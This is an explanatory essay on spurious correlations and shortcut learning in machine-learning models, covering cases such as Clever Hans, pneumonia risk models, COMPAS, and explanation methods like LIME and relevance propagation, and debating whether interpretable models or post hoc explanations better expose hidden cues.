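# Spurious correlations and biased analogies in machine-learning models, and how far opacity is to blame

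## What a spurious correlation is, and why a good test score can hide one

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. His owner, a schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people investigated in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see and what the questioner knew. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners tensed slightly as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. Hans had learned to stop when they relaxed, a cue that von Osten did not know he was giving.

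Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the horse's name for a fault in their own systems. A training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels, which are the answers people have attached to a set of examples. Sometimes the model ends up relying on something that merely accompanied the right answers. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this fault and lists typical cues in pictures, including the background, texture and secondary objects. It calls such cues spurious because their link with the label tends to change when the data change.

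### The terms

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on such a link. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model ignores.

Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Their running example is a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, both in the world and in the photographs, but this correlation is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their own features. If the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's shape would be the spurious cue. Other spurious correlations come only from the way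 people collected the data, for example when every waterbird picture happens to carry a photographer's signature. Nobody can identify the spurious cues from statistics of the photographs alone, because which cues are spurious depends on the task.

A proxy is a feature or label that stands in for something else, such as a postcode for ethnicity or medical spending for medical need. When the label is a proxy, a model can predict it accurately and still be wrong about what its developers wanted to predict.

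"Bias" has two senses that people easily confuse. In the measuring sense, a bias is a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input. In the everyday sense, the word also implies that the shift is unfair. A model that rates older patients as more likely to have heart disease has an age bias in the measuring sense, but few people would call it unfair. A difference in outcomes between groups and reliance on a spurious cue are also separate findings, and each needs its own evidence. A model may flag one group of patients more often than another because the groups differ in how ill they are, without using any shortcut. A model can also depend entirely on a spurious cue that has nothing to do with any social group.

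### How training rewards the wrong cue

Most training procedures minimise average error. Given $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, the procedure looks for a model $f$ that makes this quantity small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong answer. Nothing in the formula depends on why an answer is right, so using any cue that predicts the label lowers the penalty.

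In a made-up example, two hospitals supply 500 chest X-rays each, and every image carries its hospital's mark. At the first hospital 90% of the patients are sick, and at the second 10% are. A model reads only the mark, and answers "sick" for the first hospital and "healthy" for the second. The table shows its results on these 1,000 patients, and on another 1,000 from the same hospitals at a time when half the patients at each hospital are sick.

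| Patients | Number in the training data | Model right on | Number when half are sick | Model right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, first hospital | 450 | 450 | 250 | 250 |
| Healthy, first hospital | 50 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Sick, second hospital | 50 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Healthy, second hospital | 450 | 450 | 250 | 250 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

The model is right 90% of the time without any information about lungs. But it is wrong about every healthy patient at the first hospital and every sick patient at the second, and once the proportions of sick and healthy patients even out, it does no better than chance.

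Suppose the images also allow a yes-or-no reading of the lungs that is right for 80% of patients, sick or healthy, at either hospital. A model that follows this reading would score 80% anywhere, but on the training data that is ten points worse than the mark. Combining the two cues does not help. At the first hospital, the lungs read as healthy in 90 of the 450 sick patients and 40 of the 50 healthy ones. Most of these 130 patients are sick, so the rule with the fewest errors calls all of them sick and ignores the lungs. The same calculation applies in reverse at the second hospital. A procedure that only counts errors will therefore discard the medical content of the image, which is the correct result by the standard its developers set.

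A model that read the lungs correctly more than 90% of the time would make fewer errors than one that followed the mark. Even so, models often learn the shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the training procedure, which favours patterns that are easier to learn, and partly to noise, since the relevant features are often messier than the spurious ones. Very large models can also memorise the exceptions to a shortcut. In the example, a model could follow the mark for 900 patients and memorise the other 100 images, which would bring its training error to zero. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) adds that the usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

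### Why the test score stays high

Developers set some of the data aside at random, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they kept back. Say they keep back 100 X-rays from each hospital. A random draw roughly preserves the proportions, so about 90 patients in one batch are sick and about 10 in the other. The model that reads the mark therefore gets about 180 of the 200 right, which is 90% again. This test is good at catching a model that has only memorised its examples, but it cannot catch a rule that depends on where the examples came from, because the test images came from the same hospitals. Even half a million X-rays from each hospital would not help if they arrived in the same proportions. Geirhos and colleagues find that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear as real datasets grow.

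Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Nothing in the data favours shape, though people assume it is the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define shortcuts by their results, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. What a model learns also depends on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could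 not have taken this shortcut.

In the hospital example, splitting the 200 held-back images by hospital and diagnosis would reveal the shortcut. A subgroup is a part of the data defined by one or more attributes, and accuracy can be measured on it separately. On healthy patients from the first hospital, the model gets none of about ten images right. For this reason, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2026 survey, compares the error on the worst subgroup with the average error. The model that reads the mark has a worst-subgroup error of 100% and an average error of 10%.

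The split works only if someone recorded the hospital, suspected it mattered, and had exceptions to examine. If every patient at the first hospital were sick and every patient at the second healthy, the two revealing subgroups would be empty, and no way of dividing the test set could separate a model that uses the lungs from one that uses the marks. The 2024 survey's formal definition, which requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, fits this case badly. Steinmann and colleagues object to the definition because a cue can match the right answer every time and still be spurious. Their objection seems right, and a perfect match is the most dangerous case because the data contain no trace of the problem.

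Only data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer can then expose the shortcut. Developers can create such data by altering the inputs, or collect it elsewhere. External validation means testing a model on data from places or times not used in its development. Researchers used it to catch a pneumonia classifier that, according to Geirhos and colleagues, had learned to identify hospitals, for example by a metal token on the scan. External validation helps only if the correlation fails in the new data, so a model tested at a third hospital with the same practices as the first two would get the same misleadingly high score.

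### Equal scores, different models

With the weaker lung reading, the best-scoring model had to use the mark. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and argue that it is only part of the problem. If the lung reading were exactly 90% accurate, a model that follows the lungs and a model that follows the mark would each get 900 of the 1,000 patients right, and the score would give no reason to prefer either. Where half the patients are sick, the lung model would still get 90% right, but the mark model would get only 50%. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many models with near-equal test scores. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary details.

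A structural failure should appear in all models trained the same way, whereas an underspecified procedure should produce models that fail to different degrees. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered pictures.

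D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with a social stereotype as the cue. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model with 340 million weights, to rate how similar two sentences are, again varying only the seeds. The versions' agreement with human ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. To test whether a version relied on gender, they compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and then with "a man is walking", and took the difference between the two similarity scores. They did this for many professions and correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model without gendered associations would show no correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a version's accuracy on the task was a poor predictor of where it fell in that range.

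So a high score on this task did not require a strong reliance on gender. A developer could have picked a less stereotyped version with little or no loss in score, but only after running the second test. As D'Amour and colleagues say, such a result therefore describes one trained model, not a whole architecture. Even the least gendered version was still at about 0.3, though, which suggests that some of the reliance came from the text and design that all 100 versions shared.

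This can happen even in a small, readable model. The simplest case in the paper is a textbook model of an epidemic with two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early data determine only that difference. A rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. The two curves start out the same, but at the peak, the standard equations put about 30% of the population ill at once in the first case and under 5% in the second. Anyone can read both models in full, but reading them is not enough to show which is correct. It does let a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious rule one out, which a network with millions of weights does not allow.

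### Opacity and access

Opacity means that people cannot tell why a system decided as it did. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an essay on AI in medicine, describes three forms of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. Intentional concealment means that a company keeps the training data, code or test results secret. Technical illiteracy means that the person examining the system lacks the training to understand it. Cognitive mismatch remains even when nobody hides anything and the reader is competent, because a model's calculations over very many dimensions do not translate into human-scale reasoning.

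Burrell separated the forms because they call for different remedies, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes in extending her scheme to AI governance. According to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), explanations of a model's decisions may help with illiteracy and mismatch, whereas secrecy is harder to remedy and sometimes justified. The boundaries between the forms are not sharp. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that an expert who could understand a model in principle may be unable to in practice because it has too many weights to examine. Calling that illiteracy seems unfair. Mismatch is also partly a matter of choice, because the organisation that deploys a model picks what kind of model it is. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that opacity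 may help the organisation avoid accountability, so outsiders should not take its claims of technical opacity at face value.

What an investigator can do about a suspected shortcut depends on their access to the model. Black-box access is the ability only to submit inputs and see outputs. An investigator who suspects the hospital's mark can paint it out, or swap it for another hospital's mark, and see whether the answer changes. Two inputs that differ in only one attribute form a counterfactual pair. White-box access is the ability to inspect and alter the weights and the internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. An investigator could use it to look for where the model represents the hospital and disable that representation. Secrecy usually rules out white-box access, but even white-box access does not remove the mismatch. Neither kind of access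 includes the training data, so an investigator with full access to the model might still never see the table of 450s and 50s that produced the shortcut.

Opacity did not create the shortcut in the hospital example. A readable one-line rule, "first hospital, sick; second hospital, healthy", would have scored the same 90%, but any radiologist who read it would have rejected it. People hold four main views on how much that difference matters. Some think developers should use only readable models when the stakes are high, so that a radiologist can find such a rule and remove it. Advocates of post hoc explanation would keep the complex model and use separate methods after training to explain its decisions. Others would test the model's behaviour with counterfactual pairs, subgroups and external validation, which don't require looking inside it. A fourth group blames the data, the labels and the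 institutions behind them, since the two hospitals had different proportions of sick patients before anyone trained a model. These groups also disagree about whether the biases that researchers have reported lie in the models or in the tests, a dispute that began with gendered analogies in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words, learned from the words that appear near them in text). They disagree, too, about whether anyone can find a cue that nobody suspects, and about how common such failures are in systems that hospitals, employers and governments use.

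## The case for using only models that people can read

In the mid-1990s, Gregory Cooper, Rich Caruana and colleagues compared machine-learning methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, the neural network reached 0.86, while logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each feature a fixed weight, reached 0.77. The researchers still judged the neural network too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

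### The asthma rule

Another method in the comparison produced if-then rules. According to one, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients, the opposite of what a doctor would expect.

Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But the model was supposed to help decide whom to admit, and a hospital that sent these patients home because of their low death rate would have withheld the treatment that produced it.

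External validation would probably have missed this fault. Other hospitals also treat asthma patients aggressively, so the rule would have predicted deaths correctly there too, until doctors started to follow it.

The researchers assumed that if the rule-based method had found the pattern, the neural network had found it too. They could have repaired the network, for example by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they abandoned it because they didn't know what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive care, the network might have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive.

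The readable models had the fault, and the opaque one presumably did too, but people could find and fix it in the readable ones. Choosing a readable model still had a drawback, because a model that ranks patients less accurately will also send some of the wrong people home.

### Curves that a doctor can edit

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a type of model that is meant to avoid this price. A generalised additive model computes a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

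$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $x_j$ is one feature, such as age, and $f_j$ is a curve that training fits to that feature. For a yes-or-no outcome, $g$ converts the probability $p$ into log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues used a version that also has terms $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for some pairs of features, and a doctor can view each of these terms as a heat map.

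Each curve plots risk against one feature. In the pneumonia model, the age curve is at about −0.25 for patients under 50 and rises to about +0.35 at 85 and above. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. If a patient's other terms are all zero, the risk is about 8% at age 40 and 14% at age 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises a 10% risk to at least 23%.

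The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk in the new model. A doctor can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other curves. If the term were −0.3 (an invented figure), a patient at the baseline with asthma would have a predicted risk of about 7.6%, and changing the sign would raise it to about 13%. The doctor cannot determine from the records how far to raise the term, because they include few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment.

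Reading the curves also revealed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The people who compiled the data had entered normal rates as zero. In a talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the old neural network had also learned the chest-pain pattern. The rule-based method had produced no rule about it, so the researchers had no warning.

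The new model had an AUC of 0.858 on 14,199 patients' records, split into training and test sets, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods. The new model therefore beat logistic regression by 0.015, and the old network had beaten it by about 0.02 on the same data, so the two are roughly level.

The curves show what the model computes, but not what causes what. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the other curves. Someone who dropped asthma from the data and retrained the model might find part of its effect in the curve for wheezing.

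### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) turned the preference for models that people can read into a general rule for high-stakes decisions. She defines a black box as a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. An interpretable model has a restricted form that suits its users, such as a short list of rules, a points score or a sum of curves. She thinks no single definition of interpretability can cover every field.

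Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must predict less well on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. She argues that readability can even raise accuracy. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and training again.

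If a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one, the opaque one needs some other justification. Rudin doubts that a separate explanation can justify it, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it, and any other explanation will sometimes be wrong. Opaque models also make it harder to weigh facts they leave out and to spot data-entry errors. If forms had 130 inputs, each with a 1% chance of error, about 73% of them would contain at least one mistake.

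She argues that opaque models survive partly because a company can't charge for each use of a three-line rule that anyone can copy. She proposes barring organisations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The mandate would have little effect if such models were rare. Rudin expects them to be common because of what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

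$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $L$ is a model's error and $\varepsilon$ is the small loss people will accept. Many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, so this set may be large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. Rudin's evidence that such sets are often large is that very different algorithms frequently get similar scores on the same data. She presents this as a reason to expect simple, accurate models, but it doesn't prove that one exists for a given task.

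D'Amour and colleagues treated this abundance of equally good models as a danger. Rudin sees an opportunity in it, because experts can pick the model they understand and trust. But a preference for simplicity doesn't favour the right cue. Her methods for finding simple models minimise a sum of this kind:

$$\text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

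With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the examples to be included. In the hypothetical X-ray example, this procedure would produce a one-line rule based on the hospital's mark, and only a person reading the rule could catch the problem.

### COMPAS and the three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), bases the score on 137 questions and, as the news organisation ProPublica reported, keeps the calculations secret. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, written for ProPublica, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) followed 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest.

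| ProPublica's counts | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rearrested, but scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored medium or high, and rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that the score was unbiased because, as the third row shows, its predictions were correct about equally often for both groups. ProPublica answered that this was the viewpoint of the judges who use the score, not of a defendant whom it wrongly labels a future criminal.

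Both sides can be right about the numbers. In ProPublica's data, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were rearrested. A hypothetical score might flag 60% of the people in each group who are later rearrested, and be right about 60% of the people it flags. Among 1,000 people with a 51% rearrest rate, it would flag 510, of whom 204 would not be rearrested. Those 204 are 42% of the 490 people who are not rearrested. With a 39% rate, the figure is 156 out of 610, or 26%. Different rearrest rates are therefore enough to produce a gap much like the one ProPublica found, even if the score does not use race.

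The rearrest rates are too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces this to an error in how ProPublica built its dataset, and puts the overall rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The error affects the third row of the table but hardly changes the first two.

ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, in a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, dispute that this shows any reliance on race. They plotted the lowest score at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal record. Under the formula in Northpointe's documentation, these points should form a straight line, but they formed a curve that was steep for the young and flatter after about 33 and again after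 50. The black defendants in the county were younger on average, so an analysis that mishandles age can wrongly attribute part of the effect of age to race.

Rudin and colleagues say ProPublica treated the effect of age as linear, but ProPublica's published results use three age bands. The objection still has some force, because the bands are wide and the youngest defendants in each would tend to have the highest scores. When Rudin and colleagues removed the effect of age from the score and tried to predict the remainder, adding race improved the predictions only slightly. They suggest that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account. They can't confirm this because only the company has the formula, and publishing it would have settled much of the argument quickly.

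Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake, but because the formula was secret, he could not show that the mistake had changed his score. Publishing a formula doesn't prevent such mistakes, though. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, note that officials have also miscalculated a fully public score with only nine inputs.

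Angelino and colleagues built an alternative to COMPAS from the same Florida data. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for the best possible rule list and discards whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them will win. One of its lists reads:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
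3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In ten rounds of testing on held-back data, lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. Eight other methods, including random forests (large collections of decision trees), were not significantly more or less accurate.

This is strong evidence that courts gained no accuracy from COMPAS's secret formula, but weaker evidence about complex models in general. Predicting "no arrest" for everybody would have been right about 55% of the time, so none of the methods learned much, and complexity can't help when there is little to learn. COMPAS also isn't a machine-learning model. Experts designed it by hand, and it is opaque because the company keeps it secret. Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it.

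### Readable models can carry proxies too

Angelino and colleagues found that the rule lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predict arrest far more often for black defendants than for white ones. The lists do not use race, and when the researchers made it available to the algorithm, none of the best lists included it. But black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more recorded crimes, an average of 4.4 against 2.6. Age and prior offences therefore partly stand in for race, even in a model short enough to read easily. Rudin and colleagues show that a score based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

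People can't decide from a model's rules alone whether such a proxy is acceptable, because that depends partly on whether an arrest record measures crime equally well for both groups. But if they can read the rules, they know what they are arguing about. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage, and outsiders can't tell how much the answer counts. In a published rule list or points score, they could look up its weight and object to it.

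### What readability costs in accuracy

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data, though the result depends on which readable models they tested. The best performer is usually the explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a modern generalised additive model from Microsoft Research. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested it on health-survey data. It scored 0.8430, while four opaque models, including a neural network and a large pretrained model for tables, scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. These differences are well within the 0.005 margin the researchers had set in advance. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the pretrained one took about 19 minutes.

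*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a broader test on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUC, at 0.9188, just ahead of two opaque methods, LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168). However, it did especially well on the 16 synthetic datasets. On the other 24, it averaged about 0.908 and LightGBM about 0.909, so its lead disappears, although the difference is tiny. The more compact readable models trailed on the full set, with averages between 0.905 and 0.912.

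The simplest readable methods can perform far worse than opaque ones such as XGBoost. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several methods on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974. A single decision tree scored 0.932 on that dataset, but only 0.448 on another where XGBoost scored 0.638. Newer readable designs narrow such gaps. The paper's own readable neural network scored 0.634 on the second dataset, and *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports comparable performance for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, redesigned to show the effect of each feature in a table. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods that explicitly minimise model size take much longer to train.

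The models that match opaque ones are therefore sums of curves, often with dozens of terms, and they can have too many terms for a person to read. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its AUC was 0.7833, against 0.7835 for the best opaque method, but it had 4,456 terms. They showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients. That may be enough for a doctor who wants to understand one prediction, but an error like the asthma rule could still go unnoticed among the other terms.

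### Images and text

All these models need inputs that mean something to people. A table has a column for asthma, but an X-ray has only pixels, and a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve showing risk against the brightness of one pixel. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, it might match the head to that of a known clay-colored sparrow and the throat to another sparrow's throat, then add up the similarities to choose a species. These matches are part of the calculation, not an explanation added afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. But the features they compare still come from an ordinary deep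 network, and the measure of similarity is also learned. A user can see which two patches the network matched and still not know whether shape, colour or a photographer's signature made them similar.

Readable models are harder still to build for text. The grid project in New York used written repair records, but its final models were sparse and used meaningful features that the team had constructed over many rounds. Constructing features this way is feasible for a narrow question, such as which manhole will fail next. A language model that reads a CV and comments on it has no comparable short list of inputs, and the three technical challenges Rudin sets for the field concern logical rules, points scores and images.

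## The case for opening the model after training

A rule that allowed only readable models would keep machine learning out of many tasks that involve images or text. Advocates of post hoc explanation would allow opaque models and then look for the reasons behind their decisions. Rudin is right that such explanations will sometimes be wrong, but one reliable finding, such as that a hospital's mark raises the predicted risk, is enough for a developer to reject a model without a complete account of it.

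The first widely used methods scored parts of the input, such as patches of a picture. Later ones work on a model's internal activations, and some alter the model as well as describe it. That allows a stricter check, because if a decision depends on a cue, removing the cue should change the decision.

### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that needs only black-box access. To explain why a classifier labels a photograph "wolf", LIME divides the photograph into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and submits each copy to the classifier. It then fits a simple model $g$ that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, by minimising

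$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for the altered copy $z$, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original photograph $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. If $g$ is linear, each patch gets one weight, and these weights form a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed. The simple model only has to match the classifier near this one photograph, so LIME can work on a classifier that no simple model could imitate everywhere.

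To test whether such explanations help people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had some training in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

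The explanations clearly helped, but the conditions were easy. Snow is easy to see and name, both of the classifier's mistakes pointed to it, and nearly half the students had thought of it without help. Explanations have done worse in blind tests, where users aren't told what kind of fault to expect. Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment also doesn't show how often classifiers rely on backgrounds when nobody intends them to.

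### The photographer's tag

Nobody planted the most famous shortcut that explanation methods have found. The method behind the discovery, layer-wise relevance propagation, requires white-box access. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works. It starts from the model's output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a score. A neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes to each neuron $i$ that fed it the share

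$$R_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the amount that neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$. If a neuron with a relevance of 3 received contributions of 4 and −1, the two neurons that sent them get 4 and −1. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output, and a heatmap can display them.

Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiling faces in watermarked photographs, after making the watermark bolder on most of the smiling faces. For one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, a heatmap showed that the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and the watermark against it.

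A single heatmap can easily miss a shortcut, because many pictures don't contain the cue. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore compared heatmaps in bulk. Their procedure, spectral relevance analysis, computes a heatmap for every picture in a class and measures how similar the heatmaps are to one another. One common measure for two heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

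$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off. The procedure treats these similarities as a network of links and looks for groups of heatmaps with strong links inside the group and weak ones outside it. If a classifier recognises some horses by their shape and others by something else, the two kinds of heatmap should form separate clusters. A person then looks at a few pictures from each cluster instead of thousands of heatmaps.

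Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's copyright tag, and the classifier treated the tag as stronger evidence of a horse than the horse itself. The test score did not reveal this because the tag appeared in both the training and the test pictures. The researchers then confirmed the finding without relying on the heatmaps, by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

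This is probably the best example in favour of opening models after training. Lapuschkin and colleagues suppose that nobody had noticed the tag, although a very attentive viewer could have. But the tag was an unusually convenient cue, because each picture either had one or didn't.

Delzer and Bender tested the same clustering procedure on harder cases, using five datasets in which they already knew the cue. Most of the datasets had about ten exceptions to the shortcut in a group of 500 pictures. The procedure worked consistently only on synthetic pictures of squares, where the cue was the brightness of the background. In the smiling dataset, it assigned 30 pictures to the group of unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, but only six belonged there. In another dataset, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, the clusters often followed background colour instead. Delzer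 and Bender suspect that background colour also correlated with blond hair in their sample, so the clusters may have revealed a real shortcut other than gender.

Fully automatic clustering almost never gave usable results. Delzer and Bender had to draw the clusters by hand after trying many settings, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have done the same.

### Shortcuts learned without labels

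The horse classifier learned from labelled pictures. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which learned from a very large dataset without labels for any particular task. The model turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and developers train a small classifier on these numbers. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in the representations themselves. They published the journal version as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

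One of the models was PubMedCLIP, which had learned to match medical images with their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used its representations to train a classifier to detect COVID-19 on X-rays from two sources. The images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were all negative, while a collection hosted on GitHub had both positive and negative ones. The classifier scored 88.6% on the test set, averaged over the two classes. On the GitHub images alone it scored 75.2% and wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. The 40% is a rough figure because the test set had only 25 such patients, but the contrast with the NIH images, on which the classifier made no mistakes, is still large.

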